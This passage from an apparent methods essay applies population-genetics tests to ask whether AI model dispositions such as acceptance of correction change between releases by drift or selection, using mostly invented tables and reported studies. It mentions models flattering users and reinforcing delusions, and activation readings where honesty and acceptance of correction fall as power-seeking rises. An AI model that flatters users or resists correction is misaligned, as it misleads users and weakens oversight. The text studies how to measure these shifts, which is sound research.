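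Among the polymorphisms there are 2 non-synonymous changes for every 42 synonymous ones. At that rate, 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with 17 × 2/42 = 0.8 non-synonymous ones. There are 7, an excess of 6.2. If selection fixed the excess, its share of the non-synonymous fixed differences is 6.2/7, or about 0.88. With D for fixed differences, P for polymorphisms, and n and s for the two kinds of change, the estimated adaptive share is

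α = 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps) = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88

Biologists often report the neutrality index instead:

NI = (Pn/Ps)/(Dn/Ds) = (2/42)/(7/17) = 0.12

The index is 1 − α. It is 1 under neutrality and falls below 1 when there are too many non-synonymous fixed differences. Favourable mutations produce this pattern because they spread so quickly that a researcher who samples a few flies will seldom find one before it is fixed. They therefore add to the fixed differences but hardly at all to the polymorphisms. With 43 in place of 42, the index is 0.11 and α is 0.89.

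Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the totals are fixed and the 9 non-synonymous changes fall at random among the 44 polymorphisms and 24 fixed differences. The probability that 2 or fewer fall among the polymorphisms is 0.0073. McDonald's handbook gives 0.0067 for the version with 43 synonymous polymorphisms, and adds that the original paper reported 0.006 from a different test.

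The evidence against neutrality is good, but the estimate of α, the adaptive share, is imprecise. Metzler gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 92 for the odds ratio, the inverse of the neutrality index, so α could be anywhere between 30 and 99 per cent. The table also doesn't show what advantage the changes gave. Many biologists took it as support for the idea that one of the species had adapted to the alcohol in rotting fruit, but testing that idea requires separate evidence of how each change affects the enzyme and the fly.

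### Siblings and releases

To build the same table for a family of models, a researcher needs a list of dispositions of interest and a reference class, such as trivial habits drawn from a fixed source. A trait counts as variable if the eight sibling runs of one generation differ on it by more than repeated tests of a single sibling do. It counts as changed if two releases four generations apart differ on it by more than the margin of error.

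A site in a gene is seldom both polymorphic and a fixed difference, but a disposition can easily be both variable and changed. Counting it in both columns would break the assumption that observations are independent. Counting it only as variable would be worse, because it would remove the most changes from whichever class varies more. One solution is to split each list at random before any testing, and to use one half for the siblings and the other half for the releases. With 80 traits of each kind, the results might be:

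| | Variable among siblings | Changed between releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispositions of interest | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Reference class | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The index is (8/24)/(16/12) = 0.25. Dispositions vary among siblings a third as often as reference behaviours do, so under drift alone 12 changed reference behaviours should come with 4 changed dispositions. There are 16, so the estimated share due to selection is 12/16 = 0.75. The variation among siblings suggests that dispositions change less easily than reference behaviours. Someone who saw only the releases would calculate a ratio of 16/12, or 1.3, and might think that dispositions change slightly more easily.

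Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.017, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the index runs from 0.08 to 0.75. Real genes can give similar figures. In *Molecular population genetics of the Polycomb genes in Drosophila subobscura*, a comparison of two fly species, one gene had an index of 0.29, a p-value of 0.027 and an estimated adaptive share of 0.71. Another gene in the study had a strong but non-significant mismatch between the columns, possibly because it had so few polymorphic sites. Short lists of dispositions will often have the same problem of too little data.

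If a cell is empty, the index is zero or impossible to calculate. *Recent Positive Selection Has Acted on Genes Encoding Proteins with More Interactions*, a study of about 9,000 human genes, handles this by adding 0.5 to all four counts. If the invented table had no variable dispositions, the corrected index would be about 0.015, which should be read only as "very low".

The match between the columns is also only approximate when traits change easily, because each column counts a trait only once. In the invented table, 60 per cent of the reference behaviours vary among siblings, so many of them have probably shifted in more than one sibling. If every sibling and every generation had the same chance of shifting a trait, the neutral index for these numbers would be about 1.16 instead of 1, which makes the test slightly conservative.

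#### Probes that measure the same thing

The table's most serious weakness is that the 24 dispositions in its top row may not all be distinct. Questions about deferring to the user, accepting criticism and admitting mistakes may all measure one disposition. If the 24 entries reflect only 10 dispositions, split in about the same proportion (3 variable and 7 changed), the index falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, but the probability rises from 0.017 to 0.07. If the reference class is equally redundant, its 36 entries shrink to about 15, with 10 variable and 5 changed, and the probability rises to 0.11.

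Researchers can check for redundancy by seeing which traits vary together across siblings. Eight siblings are too few to measure this well, so it is safer to group related probes before testing and count each group once. Dividing the list more finely and testing each group separately doesn't help. In *Mutational biases and selection in mitochondrial genomes*, a study of the worm *C. elegans*, the index for 12 genes together was 0.79, which was not significant. Single-gene indices ranged from 0.42 to 3.3, and no gene showed an excess of non-synonymous changes between species. Indices for single groups of dispositions would scatter at least as widely.

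### Change measured against the spread among seeds

Dispositions are usually measured as scores. Sorting them into "changed" and "unchanged" discards most of the information, because a fall of 30 points then counts the same as a fall of 6. The continuous version of the test compares the size of the change with the variation among siblings.

Suppose a developer builds each generation on one sibling chosen without regard to the disposition. Each generation then adds an independent random step with variance σ², the variance among siblings that differ only by seed. Independent steps are as likely to cancel as to reinforce one another, so when the total change is squared, the cross-terms average out and the variances add:

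E[(z_t − z_0)²] = t × σ²

Here z_0 and z_t are the scores at the start and after t generations.

If the seed-to-seed standard deviation is 0.05, drift adds a variance of 0.0025 per generation. Over four generations the expected squared change is 0.01, so a typical change is 0.10. If acceptance of correction falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the squared change is 0.0625, or 6.25 times the expected value. The fall is 2.5 standard deviations, and if the 0.05 is exact, drift would produce a change at least that large in either direction about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the 0.05 was estimated from eight siblings, the probability is about 4 per cent, and if from three, about 13 per cent.

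Measurement error matters less here than in a comparison of siblings, because only the first and last readings contribute to it. If each reading has a standard error of 0.02, measurement error raises the expected squared change from 0.0100 to 0.0108, and this increase of 0.0008 is the same however many generations separate the two readings.

If the intermediate releases are also available, a researcher can add up the squared changes between successive releases. Suppose the score moves by +0.12, −0.11, +0.10 and −0.12. The total change is only −0.01, but the squared changes add up to 0.0509, which is about 20σ², compared with about 4σ² expected under drift. The probability of a sum at least this large under drift is about 0.0004. Selection that reverses direction could explain the result, and so could a change in how the developer trains each generation.

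Changes can also be too small for drift. If ten independent dispositions each moved by 3 points over the same four generations, their squared changes would add up to 0.009, against the 0.1 expected under drift. Drift would produce so little change in about one family in 10,000. Selection for stability could explain this, but so could repeated training. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning almost completely reset a model's political leaning, so a family that goes through such training every generation would stay close to the same place without selection.

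The reference class helps when something has inflated every change in the family, such as unreported generations. If the reference behaviours' squared changes averaged 4 times their expected values, the disposition's ratio of 6.25 is only about 1.6 times theirs. That corresponds to a change of about 1.25 standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

### Several lineages

Biologists who study separate populations of one species have a related method, the QST–FST comparison. FST, which Wright introduced, is the share of the variation in neutral genetic markers that lies between populations. It is 0 if every population has the same mixture of variants and 1 if each has become fixed for its own. QST is the corresponding share for a measured trait such as height:

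QST = V_B/(V_B + 2V_W)

V_B is the heritable variance between populations and V_W is the heritable variance within them. The 2 reflects the two copies of each gene that these animals and plants carry. If a trait has only drifted, its QST should be about equal to FST. A higher QST suggests that selection has made the populations diverge, and a lower one suggests that selection has kept them similar.

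For models, which do not carry paired genes, the formula becomes V_B/(V_B + V_W). Suppose several lineages descend from one ancestor, and developers build each generation on a single random sibling. In generation 4, the variance of siblings around their parent, V_W, is σ². The parents have drifted for three generations, so the variance between lineages, V_B, is 3σ². The expected ratio is 3σ²/(3σ² + σ²), or 0.75. The σ² cancels, so a disposition that varies a lot among siblings and a habit that varies little should both come out near 0.75. Researchers can therefore use the average for the reference behaviours as the benchmark even if they don't know the number of generations.

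Measuring a single disposition in a handful of lineages gives a very rough estimate. With five lineages and a precisely known variance among siblings, drift alone would produce a value between about 0.27 and 0.89 95% of the time. A value of 0.95 would therefore be evidence of selection in different directions. A value of 0.30 looks like strong constraint, but it is within the range expected from drift.

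Biologists try to raise all the animals or plants in one place, known as a common garden, so that differences caused by soil or food are not mistaken for inherited ones. The equivalent for models is to test every lineage with the same questions, settings and scorer. This does not remove differences in training data, which are inherited.

### Misleading results in biology

The test's estimates of α range from more than half in fruit flies to almost zero in yeast and humans. To examine how far such estimates can be trusted, Messer and Petrov (2012), in *The McDonald-Kreitman Test and its Extensions under Frequent Adaptation*, simulated a chromosome in a population of 10,000 individuals for a million generations and applied the test to the results. They knew which mutations selection had favoured, so they could compare the estimate with the true value.

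Slightly harmful mutations caused large errors. Strongly harmful ones disappear at once and affect neither column, but slightly harmful ones linger as polymorphisms and seldom become fixed, so they raise the index and hide adaptation. Geneticists commonly leave out rare variants for this reason. In one simulation the true share was 0.4, but the test gave −0.2 when Messer and Petrov left out variants carried by less than a tenth of the sample, and 0.18 when they left out those carried by less than half. Even common variants can be harmful, because a harmful variant sometimes rises alongside a favourable neighbour, becomes separated from it, and then declines slowly.

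Among AI models, a slightly harmful variant might be a curt manner that appears in a few siblings. Developers usually prefer another sibling, so curtness varies within generations but rarely changes between releases. Adding 12 such dispositions to the 8 variable ones in the invented table would raise the index from 0.25 to 0.63, and the result would be far from significant.

Messer and Petrov suggest calculating α separately for variants at each frequency and extrapolating to a frequency of 1, where slightly harmful variants should no longer contribute. This raised the estimate for human data from −0.05 to 0.13, and gave 0.57 for fruit flies. The method does not transfer easily to sibling runs. A variant is common in a species because many individuals inherited it, but each sibling trained from the same parent acquires its differences in its own training. If six out of eight siblings are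 curt, this shows how often training produces curtness, not how long curtness has survived selection.

The developer's log is better evidence. If a third of all siblings are curt, a developer choosing one at random each generation would have a 20 per cent chance of never keeping a curt one over four generations, and a less than 2 per cent chance over ten.

#### Changing numbers

A population that was once small and then grew can show a false sign of adaptation. Selection is weak in small populations, so drift fixes slightly harmful mutations. After the population grows, selection removes new mutations of the same kind before they become common. The gene then has many non-synonymous fixed differences and few non-synonymous polymorphisms. Welch (2006), in *Estimating the genomewide rate of adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila*, calls overestimation of α due to demographic change the test's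 most serious bias.

A company could produce the same pattern without its developers favouring any of the changes. Early on, it might train two runs per generation and release whichever one worked, accepting mildly unwelcome shifts in disposition because it had no better candidate. Later it might train fifty, drop any that looked odd in a quick check, and record only those that reached a full evaluation. Many dispositions would then have changed between generations, but few would vary among the recorded runs of the current one. The researcher therefore needs sibling runs from the early generations as well, and the runs that failed the quick check.

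Estimates of the past number of candidates based on the reference behaviours may be unreliable. Geneticists estimate past population sizes from synonymous sites, and Messer and Petrov give good reason to distrust the results. They ran a widely used program, DFE-alpha, on simulated populations of constant size. When they allowed the program to fit a change in population size, its estimates of α came within about 0.05 of the truth. But it inferred a nearly tenfold expansion, the largest it could report, even when the adaptive share was only about 0.1, and a fivefold expansion when there was no adaptation at all. It was fitting the effects of selection on neighbouring sites as population growth.

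#### Linked changes

Genes on one chromosome are inherited together, and so are all the dispositions of a model. This does not make neutral traits change faster over the long run, since a neutral trait is as likely to be linked to a successful variant as to an unsuccessful one. But it protects harmful variants that arise alongside a beneficial one. Messer and Petrov found that no single effective population size could account for this. In one of their runs, variants of different harmfulness behaved as if they were in populations of 5,500 and 8,500. For a variant with a disadvantage of 0.05 per cent, that difference in population size changes the chance of fixation roughly 400-fold. A test that assumes one effective size for all of a family's dispositions can be wrong by as much.

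Linkage is complete in asexual organisms, as it is in models. *The Dynamics of Genetic Draft in Rapidly Adapting Populations* (Kosheleva and Desai, 2013) analyses large asexual populations in which many favourable mutations compete. While these mutations are polymorphic, the test counts them as neutral. As adaptation becomes very fast, the true share of changes that are adaptive approaches 1, but the test's estimate approaches only one half.

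A company that develops several promising lines at once would have this problem. Suppose testers like the warm manner of one line and the bluntness of another. Both traits vary among the current candidates because selection is still going on, so the index rises. Kosheleva and Desai derive a correction, but it requires knowing how many favourable mutations separate the fittest individuals from the average, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a family of models. They also find that once a mutation has been common for long enough, its chance of taking over equals its current frequency, whether it is helpful or harmful, because by then its spread depends on the other mutations around it. Similarly, a disposition that testers liked two generations ago may have spread since then because the models that carry it were better at coding.

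#### A neutral rate that changes

The test assumes that the share of neutral mutations stays constant. In *Statistical properties of neutral evolution*, Bastolla, Porto and colleagues (2002) simulated proteins that could change freely as long as they kept a stable shape. The share of neutral mutations varied widely. Because some proteins spent long periods in sequences that tolerate few changes, the variance in the number of changes was more than twice its mean, whereas the two are equal under the standard neutral model. As a rule of thumb, Bastolla and colleagues consider the test's neutral expectation likely to hold when the two populations have similar shares of neutral mutations and differ by about ten fixed non-synonymous changes.

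The 16 changed dispositions in the invented table are close to that number. However, a model's susceptibility to change could shift abruptly, for example if a company adds training that stabilises its assistant's character. Measuring siblings at both ends of the period would reveal such a shift. If all four counts in the table had twice the variance that the usual formula assumes, the interval for the index would widen to between 0.05 and 1.2, which includes neutrality.

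### Siblings that nobody publishes

All of these comparisons need siblings, but companies do not publish the candidates they discard. Released variants are a poor substitute because they have already passed selection. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.05 among all siblings but only 0.025 among the released ones, because the company rejected the extremes. A researcher who used the smaller figure would expect drift to produce a typical change of 0.05 over four generations instead of 0.10. A test designed to have a 5 per cent false positive rate would then wrongly detect selection in about a third of families that had only drifted.

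If the parent's weights are open, outsiders can train their own sibling models. This measures the variation that the outsiders' recipe produces, which may differ from the variation that the company's recipe produces. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest this, because they found large differences between training sequences.

*Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* notes that biologists can also apply the McDonald–Kreitman test to sub-populations, for example by comparing microbes within one host and between hosts. The many models that people have fine-tuned from one open model could serve as the population within one host, and those fine-tuned from a different open model as the population within a second. This would be the cheapest first test on real models. However, the fine-tuned models differ in their training data as well as their seeds, and only those that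 someone thought worth uploading are public.

Companies could solve most of this problem without releasing any weights. For each disposition in an agreed battery, a company would need to publish only the number of siblings, the mean and variance of their scores, and the score of the one it kept. An outside auditor would have to confirm that these figures covered every candidate.

### New training recipes

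A new training recipe, such as one that adds a set of human ratings, can make every sibling more deferential than the parent while the siblings differ from one another by only a few points. Every test in this section would then reject drift, even though nobody selected among variants.

The reference class does not control for a new training recipe that targets behaviour, because human ratings will shift deference but not a model's favourite number. In the invented table, 16 dispositions changed, 12 more than the neutral expectation. A single round of new ratings that moved 12 dispositions would produce the same table and an index of 0.25. Geneticists can mostly ignore this explanation, because a mutation almost never affects a whole species at once and in the same direction.

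A record of the siblings would separate the two causes. In the earlier example, acceptance of correction fell by 0.25 over four generations. Suppose the average differences between siblings and their parent add up to −0.18 over that time. The remaining −0.07 comes from differences between the siblings the developer kept and the averages of their generations. Only this part can be due to selection or drift. It is 0.7 times the standard deviation expected from drift, 0.10, so there is no sign of selection.

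Developers also choose among training recipes. If a company tries ten versions of its human-feedback training and adopts the one that users like best, what looks like directed variation among seeds is selection among recipes. The change between generations should then be compared with the spread among the ten recipes' results, which requires a record of all ten. That spread is probably much wider than the spread among seeds. In Chang and colleagues' 150 small models, the seed of the later training accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance in compliance with harmful requests, and the pretraining data and run accounted for the rest. If a family's dispositions varied in the same proportions and the company redid every stage in each generation, a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.05 would correspond to a total of about 0.11. Over four generations the typical change would be 0.23, so a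 fall of 0.25 would be ordinary.

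## Testing whether a disposition's history has a direction

Outsiders usually lack the siblings and training recipes that the previous section's tests require. They have only the scores of successive releases, but the order of those scores can help distinguish drift from selection. If a disposition has only drifted, its score is equally likely to rise or fall at each step, regardless of the previous step, so the scores follow a random walk. Under steady selection, more of the steps go in one direction. Geneticists, palaeontologists and linguists have tests for this difference, some of which don't require an estimate of how much siblings vary. Nobody appears to have applied these tests to a disposition of AI models, so the example series below are invented.

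### Counting steps up and down

The sign test uses only the direction of each step. Under drift, a step is as likely to go up as down, so the probability that n steps all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. For five steps this is 0.06, and for six it is 0.03. The usual threshold of 0.05 therefore requires at least six steps, which means seven releases. If one step goes the other way, it requires at least nine.

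The test misses most real selection in series this short. If selection makes four steps out of five go down on average, six steps will all go down only about 26 per cent of the time.

Directed variation can also make the test reject drift. The control lineages described earlier lose an average of 1 point per generation, and about 63 per cent of their steps go down. The researcher should therefore subtract this average shift from each step before running the test.

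### Rescaling the steps

The frequency increment test also uses the sizes of the steps. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin proposed it in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013) for samples of a population taken at different times. Under drift, a variant's share changes most easily when it is near one half, and larger changes are likely over longer gaps. The test therefore divides each change by the size that drift would lead one to expect:

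Y_i = (v_i − v_{i−1}) / √(2v_{i−1}(1 − v_{i−1})(t_i − t_{i−1}))

Here v_i is the variant's share at time t_i. The formula omits the population size N because N affects every Y in the same way and so becomes part of their variance. A t-test can compare the average Y with zero without the variance being known in advance.

For a model, v could be the share of trials in which it accepts correction. This share behaves like a variant's frequency if each generation learns from a sample of its parent's answers, as in Gilestro's calculation. Suppose six successive releases accept correction in 80, 74, 71, 62, 58 and 50 per cent of trials.

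| Step | Share before | Change | Rescaled change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.06 | −0.106 |
| 2 | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.09 | −0.140 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.058 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −0.08 | −0.115 |

The rescaled changes average −0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.039. The t statistic is −0.094/(0.039/√5) = −5.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 for the same series. The t-test's p-value is smaller because the steps are similar in size as well as direction, and the sign test uses only direction.

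This advantage disappears if the change comes all at once. Suppose the scores are 80, 79, 78, 52, 51 and 50. The total fall is again 30 points and all five steps go down, but the p-value is now about 0.30 because the one large step greatly increases the variance. Similarly, in genetics the test has little power when selection is very strong, because a variant can take over between two samples, leaving no change to measure in the rest of the series. A single overhaul of a developer's training recipe could easily produce such a jump.

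With five steps, the t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a trend only if the average step is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the steps. With ten steps, the average has to be about equal to the standard deviation. If the average step is half the standard deviation, the researcher needs 34 steps, which means 35 successive generations, more than any developer has released.

The test also assumes that the rescaled steps are roughly normally distributed, which fails when the rate of a behaviour is near 0 or 1. This matters for safety-related dispositions, since a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests can move far in only one direction.

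### English verbs and the choice of time periods

The test's best-known use outside biology is by Newberry and colleagues (2017), who applied it to competing forms of English words and constructions in large collections of dated texts. They found selection towards the irregular past tense of some verbs, but drift could explain the history of many others. They also found stronger drift in rarer words, as one would expect if a word's frequency corresponds to population size.

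To calculate a form's share at a given time, a linguist has to group texts into time bins, such as decades. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus et al., 2018) showed that the test's result depends on this grouping. The same texts can produce evidence of selection with one bin length and none with another. Longer bins reduce the test's power because they leave fewer data points, but shorter bins make the shares noisier because each bin contains fewer examples.

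AI researchers would face a similar choice about which models count as releases. Suppose the company in the example also released a minor update between each pair of major releases, and the full series was 80, 83, 74, 76, 71, 60, 62, 64, 58, 47 and 50 per cent. The scores of the major releases are the same as before. But five of the ten steps go up and five go down, so the sign test gives no evidence of a direction, and the p-value of the frequency increment test rises from 0.006 to about 0.14. A researcher could choose the version with the more interesting result without intending to cheat. Researchers should therefore fix the list of releases before anyone measures the disposition.

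Archaeologists have a related problem, because a layer of pottery may have built up over decades. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, simulated people copying one another's designs at random, then pooled the designs over different lengths of time. Standard neutrality tests wrongly rejected random copying far too often when the pooling period was long enough relative to the average lifetime of a design. A researcher who takes two months to question a model through an API may also be pooling responses from different versions, since the provider can change the model during that time.

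### What it means to reject neutral copying

A null model is worth rejecting only if it corresponds to a claim somebody might hold. Blythe (2011) makes this argument about language in *Neutral Evolution*. In the simplest version of his model, a speaker remembers N occasions on which people expressed some meaning, copies one at random when speaking, and replaces another remembered occasion with the new one. The same equation describes many variations, including communities of speakers who influence one another to different degrees.

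Some linguists think that speakers become more alike simply by talking to one another, while others think that speakers prefer forms associated with prestigious groups. Neutral copying corresponds roughly to the first theory, so rejecting it would count against that theory and in favour of prestige. For a family of models, neutral copying means that no decision to keep, release or copy a model depended on the disposition, directly or through anything linked to it. The random walk assumes not only this but also that training does not push models in one direction.

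A good fit to a model of random copying can also mislead. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) studied a complete set of Australian baby names. If parents copy names at random and occasionally invent one, the share of names given to k babies should fall as k to the power −3/2, then drop faster for the most popular names. The common names matched this prediction, but the rare ones did not. A simulation in which parents were biased against new names reproduced the whole dataset. A study of only the popular names would therefore have missed the bias.

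Records of AI models have the same gap, since they mostly cover models that people know about. Researchers could compare O'Dwyer and Kandler's curve with the number of models derived from each model on Hugging Face. This would test whether people choose parent models at random, though it would not show whether any disposition affected the choice.

Wright's warning that disproving drift does not prove selection applies to culture as well. A second paper by Blythe, *Random Copying in Space* (2011), gives the example of a population divided into groups that copy mostly within themselves. Diversity can then differ from the simple model's prediction in some places even though nobody prefers one variant to another. Laboratories that reuse their own data and methods more than their rivals' are probably divided in this way.

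### Random walk, trend and stasis in fossils

The closest equivalent to a series of model releases comes from palaeontology, where researchers have a few measurements of one lineage at different times and little evidence about what caused the changes. In the 1970s David Raup proposed a random walk as the null model for such series. He claimed only that researchers could not separate the causes, not that the causes were random.

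Excursion tests measure how far a series has moved from its starting point. After n steps, a random walk is typically about σ√n from its start, where σ is the standard deviation of a single step. Michael McKinney pointed out that researchers tend to study a series because they have noticed that it moved. They should therefore compare its largest excursion with that of a random walk, rather than comparing final positions. For a long random walk, the largest excursion is between about 0.56σ√n and 2.5σ√n in 95 per cent of cases. A larger excursion suggests a trend, and a smaller one suggests stasis, in which something holds the trait near one value.

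Fred Bookstein, who developed this test in 1987, warned that it has low power. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, gives limits of roughly 0.08 and 6 for a significance level of 0.1 per cent, but the standard formulas for a long walk give about 0.41 and 3.5. Even the narrower limits are little help with AI models. If the researcher estimates σ from the series itself, the excursion divided by σ√n can never exceed √n, and it equals √n only if every step is identical. The maximum for six steps is 2.45, so no series of six or fewer steps can exceed the 95 per cent limit of 2.5. The invented fall from 80 to 50 per cent gives 2.1. If the researcher had instead estimated from siblings that σ was 5 points, the same fall would give 2.7, just above the limit.

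Philip Gingerich's method compares rates of change per generation over short and long intervals. Under a steady trend, the rate is the same over any interval. Under a random walk, the total change grows as the square root of the interval, so the rate falls as one over the square root. Under stasis, the total change doesn't grow, so the rate falls as one over the interval. On a graph of rate against interval with logarithmic axes, these patterns have slopes of 0, −0.5 and −1. Mix assigns stasis to the slope near 0 and directed change to the slope near −1, which must be a mistake. Six releases provide 15 pairs for such a graph, but the pairs share the same five steps between consecutive releases, so they contain much less information than 15 independent points would.

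Gene Hunt, in a 2006 paper on fossil series that Mix cites, instead fits all three models and compares how well they explain the data. The comparison has to penalise models with more adjustable quantities, since these always fit at least as well. The table applies the Akaike information criterion, a standard way to do this, to the invented series of six releases.

| Model | Assumption | Quantities fitted | Relative support | Support with small-sample correction |
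| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | Steps average zero | 1 | 2% | 14% |
| Trend | Steps have a non-zero average | 2 | 98% | 86% |
| Stasis | Scores scatter around a fixed value | 2 | under 1% | under 1% |

The correction increases the penalty when there are few data points, and here it raises the support for a random walk from about 2 to about 14 per cent. Even for a series this smooth, the trend is only about six times as well supported as the random walk. Measurement error also biases the comparison towards stasis, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

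Hunt (2007) surveyed about 250 fossil series and found that only about 5 per cent were best described as trends. The rest were split about evenly between random walks and stasis. Natural selection must have acted on many of those lineages, but selection that keeps changing direction can look just like a random walk.

Mix distinguishes two uses of the word "trend". A minimal trend is a change too large to be sampling error. A directed trend is also too large or too consistent to be explained by a random walk. Neither measures the strength of selection. The distinction is useful for AI models because most published comparisons of releases have looked for minimal trends.

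### The starting state and the favoured state

The tests so far ask only whether drift is a bad explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that researchers should instead compare two hypotheses, drift alone and selection together with drift, since selection never acts without chance in a finite population. In the model that Mix takes from Sober's 2008 book, a trait x changes according to

dx = a(θ − x)dt + σdB

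In the first term, θ is the favoured value of the trait and a is the strength of the pull towards it. The second term is the random walk. When a = 0, the trait changes by drift alone.

To calculate how probable the observed score is under each hypothesis, we also need the starting score and the favoured score. Suppose a model four generations after its ancestor accepts correction in 55 per cent of trials, with σ = 0.05 and a = 0.3. At this value of a, the pull closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the favoured score in each generation.

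| Starting score | Favoured score | Expected under drift | Expected under selection | Better supported by a score of 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | Selection, by 33 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Drift, by about 20,000 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 | Drift, by 1.6 to 1 |

In the second row, the score moved away from the favoured value, which is unlikely if selection was pulling towards it. In the third row, the score moved towards the favoured value, but not far enough to make selection a better explanation than drift.

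An AI developer that kept the old weights can measure the starting state, which biologists have to infer from living relatives or fossils. The favoured state, θ, is harder to establish, because nobody had a target for an unmeasured disposition. A researcher might estimate it by showing testers pairs of answers and recording which they prefer, or by measuring the disposition in the candidates that the developer chose and rejected. They should do this before they look at the series, because choosing θ afterwards can always make selection the better supported hypothesis. The pull towards θ narrows the range of likely scores, so if θ is chosen to make the observed score the expected one, that score is more probable under selection than it could ever be under drift.

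Even a good estimate of θ would not distinguish selection from directed variation, because the first term of the equation describes any pull towards a fixed value. For example, the supervised fine-tuning that reset political leanings in Liu and colleagues' experiments is equivalent to a very large a, with θ set by the fine-tuning data.

### Successive releases of real models

Most of the published series have only one or two steps. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent.

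GPT-4's fall was mostly a change in habit rather than a loss of ability. When asked to reason step by step, the March version did so, in replies averaging 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged about 4 characters and called nearly every number composite, which was correct half the time because half the test numbers were composite. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. Each of these results is a single change between two versions, so none can show a direction. As Kaplan notes, the study included a useful control, in which Chen and colleagues asked the same version again and found that 2.8 per cent of one model's answers and 7.0 per cent of the other's changed.

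*ChatLog* (2023) has more readings, with monthly scores for ChatGPT on language tasks. On a test of identifying emotions in text, ChatGPT scored 24.9 per cent in June, 28.9 in July and 25.1 in September. The larger changes came between March and April and between June and July, while scores were stable in April and May, which suggests that OpenAI updated the model about twice. Seven monthly readings would then cover only two or three generational steps. Measuring an unchanged model more often reduces measurement error but does not help test for direction.

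*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports a much larger shift in ChatGPT-5. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The paper compares its results from early October 2025 with results for the same prompts from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as intense as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour was more intense by a similar factor, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

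ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. But the reversal is again only one step, and drift is unlikely to explain it. News reports and lawsuits had made these behaviours a public problem for OpenAI, so the company had a strong reason to change them on purpose.

*The Moving Target* covers more families, comparing three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. The average size of the change between neighbouring generations was well above the study's "no-drift" reference, which describes models whose behaviour has not changed. The result therefore shows that the models changed (a minimal trend), but not that they changed in a consistent direction. Averaging the absolute sizes of the changes also discards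 their direction.

Naser's 2026 study of moral values across released editions of 14 models, which Kaplan cites, is closer to the subject of unmeasured dispositions. Kaplan criticizes it and the ChatGPT studies for not stating how small a change their measurements could detect. A random-walk test on Naser's data would also need the scores in order of release within each family, and enough releases in at least one family. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also traces the values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families over successive releases.

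### Pooling many dispositions

Because long series are so rare, a researcher might combine many short ones, for example by measuring 40 dispositions in each of three releases. Each disposition then has two steps, which go the same way half the time under a random walk. If the dispositions are independent, about 20 of the 40 should have both steps in the same direction, and a count of 27 or more, or 13 or fewer, would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. Measurement error lowers the expected count, because an error in the middle reading pushes the two steps in opposite directions. If the readings were pure noise, only a third of the dispositions would be expected to move the same way twice.

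Dispositions are not independent, however, and Kaplan's readings of Qwen's internal activations show how closely they can move together. The table gives the change in each reading as the harmful share of the training data increased, in thousandths of the typical length of the model's activation vector.

| Harmful share | Honesty | Acceptance of correction | Power-seeking | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
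| 25% | −12.8 | −12.9 | +8.8 | +7.8 |
| 50% | −27.9 | −26.8 | +21.3 | +20.3 |
| 75% | −43.3 | −40.2 | +30.7 | +33.6 |
| 100% | −65.7 | −71.8 | +43.1 | +58.2 |

Treating these as four separate traits with consistent trends would count one cause four times. If n measurements have an average correlation r, their average is only as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, 40 dispositions give about as much precision as 4.5 independent ones. Kaplan changed the training data deliberately, so the table does not show how strongly dispositions are correlated when only the seed changes. Estimating the effective number of independent dispositions would require measuring that correlation in siblings.

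A randomisation test does not require an estimate of the correlation. Under a random walk with symmetric steps, all the changes in one generation were equally likely to have gone the opposite way together. The researcher therefore reverses the signs of whole generations, in every possible combination, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Five steps have only 32 combinations, and reversing all five gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, however many dispositions the researcher measured. The sign test has the same minimum.

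Testing more dispositions separately also produces more false trends. Among 40 independent dispositions with six steps each, drift alone would on average move one or two in the same direction at every step.

Pooling separate families adds information. The four families in *The Moving Target* have eight generational steps in total, which would allow a p-value as low as 0.008. But a p-value that low requires a disposition to move in the same direction in all four families, and the families have to be independent, which is doubtful if their developers trained on the same data.

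### Series long enough to test

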